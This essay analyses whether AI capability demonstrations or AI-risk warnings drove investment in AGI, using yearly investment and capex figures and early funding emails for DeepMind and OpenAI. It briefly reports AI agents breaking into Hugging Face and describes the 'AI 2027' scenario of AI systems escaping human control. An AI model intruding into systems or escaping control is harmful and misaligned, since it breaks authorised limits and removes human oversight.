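# Capability demonstrations and risk arguments as causes of investment in AGI

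## What is being compared, and why the two causes are hard to separate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than one task such as playing chess or reading handwriting. Around 2010 it was a fringe goal pursued by a few small groups. Since 2012 private investors, the large technology companies and several governments have put enormous and growing sums into it. One explanation for that growth is that people saw AI systems win matches, write passable prose and answer anybody's questions. Another is that warnings that AGI might kill everyone made the idea of building it look serious and urgent. How much of the investment does each explain?

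Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known claim that risk arguments led to investment in AGI. "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else," he wrote on Twitter on 3 February 2023, in a post reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He was referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has spent most of his career arguing that machines smarter than people would probably destroy humanity. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, helped the London AI lab DeepMind get funding when AGI was not a respectable subject, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

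Altman was needling a critic, and he added a joke about the Nobel Peace Prize. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), read the post as partly trolling but also correct. The three grounds can be checked because they concern particular people and decisions, whereas nobody can check a ranking of everyone who ever sped up AGI. Altman has more authority on OpenAI, which he co-founded, than on DeepMind, which he had no part in founding.

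### Four terms

A capability demonstration is a result or product that shows an audience what an AI system can do. Three recur in accounts of the boom. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, could take on a new writing task after seeing a few examples of it. OpenAI opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and Altman introduced it as "an early demo of what's possible" in a launch message that Willison quotes.

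Other cases are harder to classify, such as a model that its maker withholds as too dangerous. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, the forerunner of GPT-3, in 2019, and Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in 2026 because of what it could do to computer security. Such an announcement is both a warning and a sign to investors that the company has built something powerful. Accidents can also serve as both. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks people were arguing over the break-in as evidence of how far AI had come. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Altman's belief alongside an expert's reply that the breach didn't prove it. The singularity is the supposed moment when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow. These cases are both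 capability demonstrations and risk arguments, and counting them as only one would prejudge the comparison.

A risk argument is a text or speech whose main claim is that advanced AI could cause catastrophe. AI risk advocacy is the organised effort to spread such arguments and get people to act on them. Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in TIME, which called for governments to shut down the largest AI computing centres, is a clear example of a risk argument. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime, is a doubtful one, because a listener could take it as a warning or as a reason to invest. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented the remark as a contrast between existential danger and economic paradise.

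A lot of influential writing about AGI makes no argument about risk. Some of it predicts powerful AI. In his 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", reported on by Fortune (2025), Altman emphasized speed, imagining researchers using AI to do ten years' work in one year, or even in a month. Other writing urges a national race. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has described recurring claims that AGI is months away, that it is inevitable, and that American prosperity and dominance depend on it. Both kinds of writing can encourage investment without mentioning disaster, so a study that counts all dramatic writing about AGI as risk argument will overstate the effect of warnings on investment.

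The distinction matters for Altman's post because he credited Yudkowsky, who has written in several genres, rather than a particular kind of text. Torres points out that a mailing list Yudkowsky set up in 2001 included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its topics. The Singularity Summit, a yearly conference Yudkowsky founded in 2006 with the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, covered potential benefits as well as dangers. A profile in DT Next mentions employees of leading AI companies who say his Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. If Yudkowsky did accelerate AGI, part of that effect came from his enthusiasm, his fiction and the introductions he made, rather than from his warnings.

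AGI investment means money spent to build general AI systems. It covers the funding of AI labs, the data centres and chips they use, and state programmes with that aim. Microsoft's $13 billion for OpenAI easily qualifies. A new data centre that trains a language model in the spring and runs ordinary business software in the autumn qualifies only in part, and company accounts rarely show the split. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* also notes that the builders share no definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Any total for AGI investment is therefore approximate.

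The marginal effect of a cause is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Usually nobody can observe what would have happened, but an earlier plan sometimes indicates it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that his company would delay the main training run of its next model from November to January, chiefly to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, gives the delay as at least six weeks. Because the old schedule is known, so is the marginal effect of the concern, at least on timing. The effect was a delay, which shows that concern about danger can slow spending as well as speed it up.

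DeepMind's founders met their first big backer, Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, but how much the company owed to the Summit is doubtful. Torres writes that without it DeepMind might not have got going, "or at least not when it did", which leaves the size of the effect open. If no other investor would have backed the company, the Summit's marginal effect includes everything DeepMind went on to do. If Demis Hassabis, its chief founder, would have found someone else by the following spring, the Summit only brought DeepMind's start forward by a few months. The effect therefore depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon after. The same doubt applies to demonstrations. Anthropic had an early version of its own chatbot, Claude, in private testing before ChatGPT came out, so some of what people credit to ChatGPT might have happened whichever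 company released a chatbot first.

### Three rival answers

Many people in and around the industry hold that demonstrations caused nearly all of the investment. Investors respond to products they can try and revenue they can foresee, and a system that writes usable computer code can attract them without any argument about risk. The order of events favours this view. The risk literature was well established by 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide public with his book *Superintelligence*, but the very large sums came years later, after AI systems had begun to impress people. Yudkowsky's career also fits. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, notes that he had been writing about doom for a long time before he got a TIME essay and a TED talk, and that both came only after large advances in AI capabilities. Some of the readers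 who replied thought profit, power and status were enough to explain the present race. One argued that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it sooner or later, with or without warnings.

Torres takes the strongest form of the opposite view, that risk writing and the circles around it brought the first labs their founders and their money, and that without the "doomers" there would probably be no AGI race today. The evidence is biographical. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" on LessWrong a year after the company began. Altman wrote in 2015, the year OpenAI started, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk, another OpenAI founder, said much the same. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky, invested in both DeepMind and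 Anthropic. Some writers who are not hostile to the industry also see this influence. Alton's Spectator piece, *The end is nigh*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. These connections are real, and the founding money needs separate examination, but a connection shows only that an influence was present. Torres's conclusion also requires that the labs, or something like them, would have been unlikely without that influence.

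A third group of critics thinks that the warnings are a way of raising money. On this view, a chief executive who says his product might end the world is advertising how powerful it is. New Lines Magazine describes a technology industry long used to large claims that serve to "raise profiles and woo credulous investors". Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the seller's boasts but presents them as dangers. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that critics who describe Meta's advertising as a mind-control ray are repeating what its investors would like to believe. A reader replying to Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, which asks the firms to stop their "doom trolling", compared them with the oil industry. The reader thought that AI companies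 advertise the harm they do, where oil companies hid it, in order to raise their share price or attract investment.

Not all of the industry's critics accept this. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, a 2025 essay, grants that there is plenty of hype but calls the habit of dismissing AI talk as advertising "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. The sales-pitch explanation also suits a company with something to sell, but it does much less to explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote as they did earlier, when they had no product or shareholders.

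The answers conflict less than their supporters suppose, because they mostly concern different years. Someone could believe that risk writing mattered around 2010 to 2015, that demonstrations became the main cause afterwards, and that companies later learned to use fear in their publicity. The supporters mainly disagree about how much of the later investment to attribute to the earlier writing.

### Why the order of events settles so little

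The difficulty comes from a short causal chain:

risk writing → labs → demonstrations → money

Suppose a warning persuades someone to found or fund a lab, the lab builds a system that astonishes the public, and investors rush in. A chart of investment would show a jump after the demonstration and nothing much after the warning. The chart would be accurate, and anyone who concluded from it that the warning was irrelevant would be wrong. The writing had an indirect effect, one that passes through demonstrations because it helped to produce them. A direct effect skips them: an investor reads that AI may become powerful enough to overthrow governments, decides that it must then be powerful enough to make money, and buys. As a rough sum,

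total effect of writing = direct effect + (*a* × *b* × *c*)

where *a* is how far the writing changed which labs existed and when, *b* is how far those changes altered which demonstrations appeared and when, and *c* is how much money the demonstrations drew. Real effects do not come in such tidy units, and money drawn by one demonstration helps to pay for the next. Still, the multiplication shows where people actually disagree. Almost everyone agrees that *c* is large. Torres needs *a* and *b* to be large as well. One of the LessWrong commenters accepts that Yudkowsky may have mattered to OpenAI's founding but doubts that OpenAI was pivotal for the technology, which is a doubt about *b* alone. If *b* is close to zero, the whole indirect effect vanishes, however vivid the story of the founding. The sales-pitch answer is a claim about the direct effect and could be true whatever the other numbers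 are.

A researcher who holds demonstrations constant and asks whether risk writing added anything will therefore measure only its direct effect. The opposite mistake is to find a warning somewhere in a lab's origins and credit it with everything the lab later earned. Another LessWrong commenter compared this to blaming Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity for Hiroshima.

An indirect effect can come through the people who carry ideas into laboratories, as well as through founding money. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj describes how effective altruists, members of a movement that took up AI danger early, contributed to the technical work behind the boom. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent a training method in which human ratings teach a model to give useful answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also helped make chatbots pleasant to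 use. Others worked out how predictably language models improve with size, which made spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one less of a gamble. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei also pressed OpenAI to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer for the successor to GPT-2, though many colleagues had doubts.

That successor was GPT-3. So someone worried about AI risk had a part in one of the standard examples of the power of demonstrations. It is harder to tell whether the worry made the difference. Amodei's stated reason was that scaling up language models was the fastest path to AGI, and an enthusiast with no such worry would have given the same reason. henryaj also admits that all of this might have happened anyway.

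Dates also mislead because a public demonstration sometimes comes after the investment it seems to explain. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten observed that steady progress inside a company looks like a sudden leap to outsiders on the day Lee Sedol loses to AlphaGo. An investor who could see that progress from the inside may have invested long before the match.

Capability demonstrations also influence warnings about risk. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Yudkowsky's TIME essay followed in March 2023, and in May hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Looking back on the year, TIME recalled that the essay had reached the White House press briefing room. It probably would not have had that reception without ChatGPT. Financial Express' *'Trust us': Billionaire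 Sam Altman hits back at AI debate 'framing'* reports that Altman drew the same connection at a conference in September 2026, saying people were alarmed because the models had come further and faster than anyone had expected. The LessWrong post describes influence in both directions, with talk of doom drawing talent and funders to AI and each advance in AI making that talk more worth hearing.

Warnings and demonstrations therefore arrive together. When Amodei announced his delay on 30 November 2026, he also called for a speed limit on AI development, and within hours Altman had called for limits on superintelligent systems. At the time, mathematicians were in uproar over a reported AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An investor who bought or sold AI shares that week could have been reacting to the warnings, the reported solution or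 both.

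## Investment totals before and after major results and texts

If demonstrations caused most of the investment, it should have grown faster after them than before. If warnings drew money directly, investment should also have grown faster after the best-known warnings. Yearly totals are a crude test, but they cover the whole period. Investment in AI companies fell in the year after ChatGPT came out, and the largest jump came in 2025, more than two years after the release.

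### The yearly figures

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes a series on corporate AI investment that goes back to 2013. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) defines this investment as the sum of private investment (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings. The private investment figures cover companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026), which republishes these figures, notes that they exclude public companies and companies' internal spending. They therefore miss most of what the technology giants spend on data centres and chips.

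That spending appears in their accounts as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft spend far more than anyone else. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, a yearly count by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald, gives the table's figures for 2024 and 2025, and the 2023 figure is calculated from his growth rates. The earlier figures are rougher. Those for 2015 and 2020 come from a chart on the data-graphics site Voronoi. The 2022 figure, which includes the software company Oracle, comes from Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*. The 2026 figure is the sum of the four companies' October forecasts, from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*.

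Amounts are in billions of US dollars, not adjusted for inflation. The change from the previous year is in brackets, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Year | All corporate AI investment | Private part | Capex of the four companies | Results | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – | – | Atari-playing agent (December) | |
| 2014 | 19.0 (+31%) | – | – | | *Superintelligence* |
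| 2015 | 25.4 (+34%) | – | 24 | | |
| 2016 | 33.8 (+33%) | – | – | AlphaGo (March) | |
| 2017 | 53.7 (+59%) | – | – | | |
| 2018 | 79.6 (+48%) | 43.1 | – | | |
| 2019 | 103.3 (+30%) | 58.2 (+35%) | – | | |
| 2020 | 221.9 (+115%) | 73.8 (+27%) | 94 | GPT-3 (mid-year) | |
| 2021 | 360.7 (+63%) | 145.4 (+97%) | – | | |
| 2022 | 253.3 (−30%) | 113.0 (−22%) | 158, with Oracle | ChatGPT (30 November) | |
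| 2023 | 201.0 (−21%) | 104.3 (−8%) | 102, without Amazon | | Pause letter (March), extinction statement (May) |
| 2024 | 253.0 (+26%) | 151.5 (+45%) | 251 | | |
| 2025 | 581.7 (+130%) | 344.7 (+128%) | 416 (+66%) | DeepSeek R1 (January) | "AI 2027" (April) |
| 2026 | – | – | 720–740 planned | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September) |

Generative AI, which produces text, pictures or computer code, received $170.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, nearly half the total. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gave $33.9 billion for 2024. That would make the rise fivefold, but the 2026 edition reports growth of only more than 200%, so Stanford has probably revised the 2024 figure upwards. Whichever 2024 figure is used, private investment in all other AI companies also rose by almost half or more in 2025, so generative AI doesn't account for the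 whole increase.

Stanford has revised its totals for other years too. Diaz (2023), on the news site Quartz, reported the totals at the time as $276.1 billion for 2021 and $189.6 billion for 2022. In the current edition they are $360.7 billion and $253.3 billion. The fall between the two years is about 30% in both versions, which suggests that the growth rates are safer to use than the amounts. Capex figures can differ because sources count different things. Stanford HAI gives Google more than $150 billion for 2025, while Platformonomics and Compare the Cloud both give about $91.5 billion.

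Neither series isolates AGI investment. The deals include companies that apply AI to medicine, insurance or farm machinery, and an acquisition mostly transfers an existing business to a new owner. Amazon's capex includes warehouses and delivery trucks. Even the AI chips that the giants buy go largely to uses other than AGI. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth, finds that the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Adding the columns together would also count some money twice, because a lab pays much of what it raises from investors to a cloud company, which spends it on a data centre.

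### From Atari to AlphaGo

In December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. Total AI investment rose by 31% the next year. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and investment rose by 34% in 2015. No abrupt change in investment is visible at either date, but there is no growth rate from before the Atari program to compare with.

The investment totals are weak evidence of whether the book or the program mattered to AGI. In 2015 the total grew by more than $6 billion, most of it for purposes unrelated to general intelligence. A few hundred million dollars for a lab such as DeepMind would be hard to detect in an increase that large, even if a single book had persuaded the backers.

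AlphaGo looks more likely to have increased investment. Growth stayed at 33% in 2016 and then reached 59% in 2017, the fastest rate of the decade before GPT-3. This pattern would fit investors watching the match in March 2016 and closing deals over the next year and a half. But CB Insights (2017), a firm that tracks start-up funding, found that deals and dollars had been rising since 2012. Growth also slowed after 2017, with start-up funding rising by 32% in 2018 and 20% in 2019, according to a CB Insights count reported in VentureBeat's *AI startup funding hit new high of $26.6 billion in 2019*.

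The fields that drew the most money by 2019 were self-driving cars, drug research, finance and facial recognition. AlphaGo may well have convinced investors that machine learning worked, but most of them then funded narrow applications of it. Investment also shifted between countries, which world totals do not show. According to estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which Science|Business reproduces in *Total estimated investments in AI start-ups*, Chinese companies attracted 3% of the world's AI start-up investment in 2015 and 36% in 2017. Such a large increase after AlphaGo's match suggests a connection. But the World Economic Forum's *AI funding grew 592% in four years* (2019) connects the growth of Chinese and European AI start-ups with government programmes, so private enthusiasm was at most one of the causes.

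### GPT-3 and cheap money

Corporate AI investment more than doubled in 2020, but GPT-3 is unlikely to have caused the increase. Excitement about a new kind of AI would probably show up first in private investment, which rose by 27%, more slowly than in 2019. Mergers and acquisitions barely changed. Most of the $119 billion increase came from minority stakes and public share offerings, where a few very large transactions can determine the annual total.

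The figures for 2021 are more consistent with GPT-3 having increased investment. Private investment almost doubled that year, and a delay of six to eighteen months between an impressive result and the resulting deals is plausible. But in 2022 private investment fell by 22% and total investment by 30%, even though OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 became a public sensation that year. This decline would be surprising if demonstrations alone drove investment.

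Interest rates are a simpler explanation for both the peak and the fall. The US Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero in March 2020, when the pandemic struck, and began raising it again in March 2022. Investors expect young AI companies to make their profits far in the future, and higher rates reduce what those profits are worth today. A dollar earned in ten years is worth about 90 cents today if safe investments pay 1% a year, and about 61 cents if they pay 5%. Low rates also push pension funds and other large investors towards riskier holdings, including venture capital. Our World in Data lists interest rates and investor sentiment among the factors unrelated to AI that can change the private AI investment figures.

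Interest rates affect all start-ups, so comparing AI companies with start-ups in general helps separate the effect of rates from causes specific to AI. VentureBeat reports that in 2019 total US venture capital dipped while investment in American AI start-ups reached a record $18.4 billion, so something specific to AI was attracting investors that year. The AI totals for 2021 and 2022 don't show this on their own, because they would have changed with interest rates even if investors had never heard of GPT-3.

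Interest rates cannot explain everything either. In 2025 they were still well above their 2021 level, yet private AI investment was more than twice as high as in 2021. Capex also seems to have kept growing through the downturn, from about $94 billion in 2020 to about $158 billion in 2022, though the second figure includes Oracle. The technology giants could keep spending because they had cash reserves, which start-ups that depend on their next funding round lack. S&P Global (2026) calculates that in 2021 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capex, three times the ratio at the height of the dot-com boom. It adds that investment cycles have historically persisted even as central banks tightened credit.

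### ChatGPT and the slow turn of 2023

ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November 2022, so 2023 was effectively the first year after its release. Private AI investment fell by 8% that year and total corporate investment by 21%, so there was no immediate surge in the totals. Both had fallen faster in 2022, however, and ChatGPT may have slowed the decline.

Capex generally responded no faster. According to Platformonomics, Meta and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, cut their capex in 2023, while Google's stayed almost flat at about $32 billion. Only Microsoft, which already had a partnership with OpenAI, spent much more, raising its capex by 45%. The others followed in 2024, when Amazon Web Services doubled its capex and Google raised its own by 63%. ChatGPT had caused an internal "Code Red" at Google, but more than a year passed before the company visibly sped up construction.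 Sites, power connections and chips take time to secure, even for a firm that has built data centres for decades.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* puts the growth for these four companies and Oracle at 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The early Voronoi figures work out at about 32% a year between 2015 and 2020, so capex growth did speed up considerably. However, Epoch AI's trend line starts at GPT-4's release, so it can't show that the change happened then. In the company accounts, the change appears in 2024 for every company except Microsoft.

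Total AI investment can also stay flat while money moves from one kind of AI company to another. *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) notes that OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion in early 2023 to about $80 billion a year later, while its revenue was still small. Investors were paying for what its models could do. ChatGPT may have shifted money towards general-purpose AI while total AI investment was shrinking, well before it increased that total, and this shift counts when measuring AGI investment.

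The pause letter and the extinction statement, two of the most prominent warnings, appeared in March and May 2023. The letter asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Private investment then rose by 45% in 2024. The warnings may have advertised the technology, or ChatGPT's effect on investment may have taken a year to appear. The second explanation has better support, because Google's delay shows how such a lag arises. The figures rule out the possibility that the letter scared away many investors.

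### 2025 and 2026

Private investment grew by 128% in 2025, after growing by 45% in 2024, the sharpest change in the deal series. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. In April a group of forecasters published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and escape human control. The timing of both is consistent with the increase, but several of the year's largest commitments came too early for either to have caused them.

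On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a data-centre venture worth between $100 billion and $500 billion. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart six days later, on 27 January. OpenAI announced its $40 billion funding round on 31 March, days before "AI 2027" appeared. The round equals about 12% of the year's private investment. Investors made 28 deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, compared with 15 in 2024. Because a few deals make up so much of the total, the timing of one can change the growth rate of global investment.

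Capex growth hardly changed after R1. Platformonomics' growth rates imply that Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $102 billion in 2023, $167 billion in 2024 and $282 billion in 2025. Their spending rose 65% in the year before R1 and 68% in the year after. R1's success with modest means might have persuaded these companies that they needed fewer chips, but their spending growth did not slow.

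In January 2026 the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion between them that year. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. At the end of that month, after the first quarterly results of the year, Fortune's *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) reported that the total could pass $700 billion, and by July the forecasts had reached $720–745 billion. Part of that increase is an artefact of how Microsoft's spending was estimated. Microsoft gives no forecast for the calendar year, and Fitzgerald raised his estimate for it from "$140+ billion" in January to $175 billion later. Without Microsoft, the midpoint of the plans rose by about 10% between January and July. The companies cited growing demand for AI computing, and it is hard to tell whether Mythos Preview, which few customers could use, added to that demand.

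Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", his call for the industry to slow down together, in September 2026. In October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast spending of $720–740 billion in total. Amazon and Google left their plans unchanged, Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The four companies' third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Fitzgerald expects the total to reach a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of the market. The forecasts came six or seven weeks after the essay, which is too soon for it to have changed a construction programme, so the lack of a response is not evidence that the essay failed.

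In October, the companies gave commercial reasons for their spending. Amazon predicted that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence in his notes on each company's results, found none for Amazon or Google. Executives may keep larger ambitions to themselves when they talk to shareholders on an earnings call. Still, if the promise or danger of superhuman AI had been their main argument for the spending, the call would have been a natural place to make it.

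### Revenue, rivals and the limits of dates

Current sales explain only part of the spending. Poleg, who maintains a public dashboard of company accounts, finds that the capex of the five largest builders has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex vs cash flow* shows capex growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, rates at which capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That projection was roughly right. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, from the Turkish financial site hisse.net, the four giants had $496.7 billion of capex and $498 billion of operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier, their operating cash flow had exceeded capex by $144 billion.

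The companies are therefore betting on future revenue. Their estimates of it presumably depend on demonstrations and on the fear that a rival will get there first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he wants his company to have "industry-leading levels of compute", a goal that rises whenever a competitor builds more. Once such a race has started, spending can climb for years without any new result or text. It can also fall for reasons internal to one company. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed data-centre construction and gave up leases on a large amount of capacity while it renegotiated its contract with OpenAI, then reversed course a quarter later.

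Interest rates should matter more to capital spending now that the largest technology companies have begun to fund it with outside investors' money. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. The 2021 pattern, in which cheap credit and AI news increased together, could then return on a larger scale.

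Researchers can date training compute, the number of calculations that go into making a model, to a particular model without relying on the announcement of a deal, which would avoid some of these problems. But labs buy compute with the money already in the table, so a change in its growth after ChatGPT would mostly repeat the funding figures with a delay. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic to their growth in revenue and funding, and Stanford HAI estimates that they spent $16.3 billion and $6.8 billion on it respectively in 2025. A later change might have nothing to do with demand. Epoch AI expects the labs to take a much larger share of the world's chips within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast factories can make more.

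Comparing dates has a weakness that better data would not fix. Total AI investment rose in ten of the twelve years after 2013, so growth would usually follow even a date chosen at random. An event stands out only if unusually fast growth followed it, and there are only twelve annual growth rates to judge by. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement also all appeared within six months, so yearly totals cannot separate their effects.

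Before-and-after comparisons are also harder because companies can announce deals years before they spend the money. In September 2025, OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle for five years of computing capacity, beginning in 2027. Google had $924 billion of commitments to future purchases at the end of September 2026. Spending recorded in 2028 may therefore result from a decision made in 2025, for reasons formed even earlier.

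These series also mostly leave out state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than the $131.8 billion of private investment it counts in China from 2013 to 2025. A result or warning could have had a large effect on Chinese government investment that doesn't appear in the table.

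## Why early backers funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The money that started the AGI labs was too small to show up clearly in yearly investment totals. Donors gave OpenAI roughly $130 million in its early years, less than 0.1% of the corporate AI investment that Stanford counts for 2016 to 2018. Finding out why they gave it requires studying individual decisions. Political scientists do this through process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision from dated documents and testimony to see which causes were present when someone made it.

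The best evidence of a backer's motive is a private message the backer wrote while deciding. Press releases and later testimony are less reliable, because people write press releases for an audience and testify years later while trying to win a lawsuit. For example, when Musk and Altman were drafting OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015, Musk wrote in an email that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists that email among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

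Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made an unusual number of private messages public. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had used his charitable gifts to build a business for their own gain. A federal jury in Oakland heard the case in the spring of 2026 and sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Musk's lawyers had good reason to choose documents that showed idealistic donors and a calculating Microsoft. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 of the filings, warns that they are a partial record selected to support his claims. OpenAI isn't neutral either, and runs a web page that attributes Musk's lawsuits to jealousy. But most of the emails were written years before the suit, without a jury in mind.

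### DeepMind's first investors

There is much less evidence about DeepMind's early backers, and nearly all of it is recollection. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, was an early investor, and DeepMind's founders had met Thiel through Yudkowsky's Singularity Summit.

An introduction gets a founder a hearing but doesn't explain why the investor then agrees to invest. Shortform (2026) summarises an interview in which Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, gives an ordinary venture capitalist's reason: Thiel encouraged his partners to make unlikely bets because those produce the greatest returns. Mallaby says that Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end. This is weak evidence, because it is a summary of an interview in which Mallaby was reconstructing events more than a decade old. Even if his account is right,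 Yudkowsky may still have mattered, if only for the introduction.

Tallinn's investment in DeepMind is a better candidate for risk-motivated funding, since Yudkowsky's writing had led him to the subject of AI danger. Funding is risk-motivated here if the funder cited AI danger as a main reason for it.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, about a month after the Atari program became public. Companies rarely negotiate such a purchase in a month, so people at Google had probably seen the work, or heard about it in detail, before the public did. Google was already investing heavily in machine learning, so it had reason to want DeepMind's team even without being persuaded by arguments about catastrophic risk.

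### Why Musk paid for OpenAI

OpenAI's early funding is far better documented. In June 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a lab that would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied that he agreed with all of it. When Altman asked in October for a $100 million commitment, Musk wanted to settle governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November he wrote that he would give the lab his own time, despite running two other companies, because if he really believed that AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief".

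Musk's message is some of the best evidence of a risk-motivated gift, because he wrote it privately, to a partner who already agreed with him, eight years before he sued. He also saw how the gift might go wrong. In April 2016 he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, and described OpenAI as a non-profit developing safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

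Musk proposed calling the lab that became OpenAI "Freemind", as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever later reminded him that he feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", and said they feared it too. This fear about who would control AGI differs from Yudkowsky's fear that nobody would control it. It still counts as a risk argument, since a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe. But it is a stronger reason to found a rival lab, because someone who thinks that any AGI would kill everyone has little reason to fund another attempt to build one.

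Musk funded OpenAI because he was worried about the risks of AI, and DeepMind's progress made those risks look more urgent to him. In December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo's match, he wrote in an email that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he worried OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. Both risk arguments and capability demonstrations influenced his decision, and the emails don't show how much each contributed.

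Competition determined the size of OpenAI's founding pledge. According to the account OpenAI (2024) published in reply to Musk's suit, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion. He wrote in an email, which Fortune (2024) quotes at more length, that a smaller number would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

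Musk did not cover the shortfall. OpenAI says the non-profit received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else, or about 13% of the advertised $1 billion. OpenAI published those figures while defending itself, and Musk had claimed on social media to have given around $100 million. But his own side used a lower figure than OpenAI's at the trial. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that his lawyer argued Musk had created a charitable trust by donating $38 million. That figure is the safest because a plaintiff has no reason to understate his own gift.

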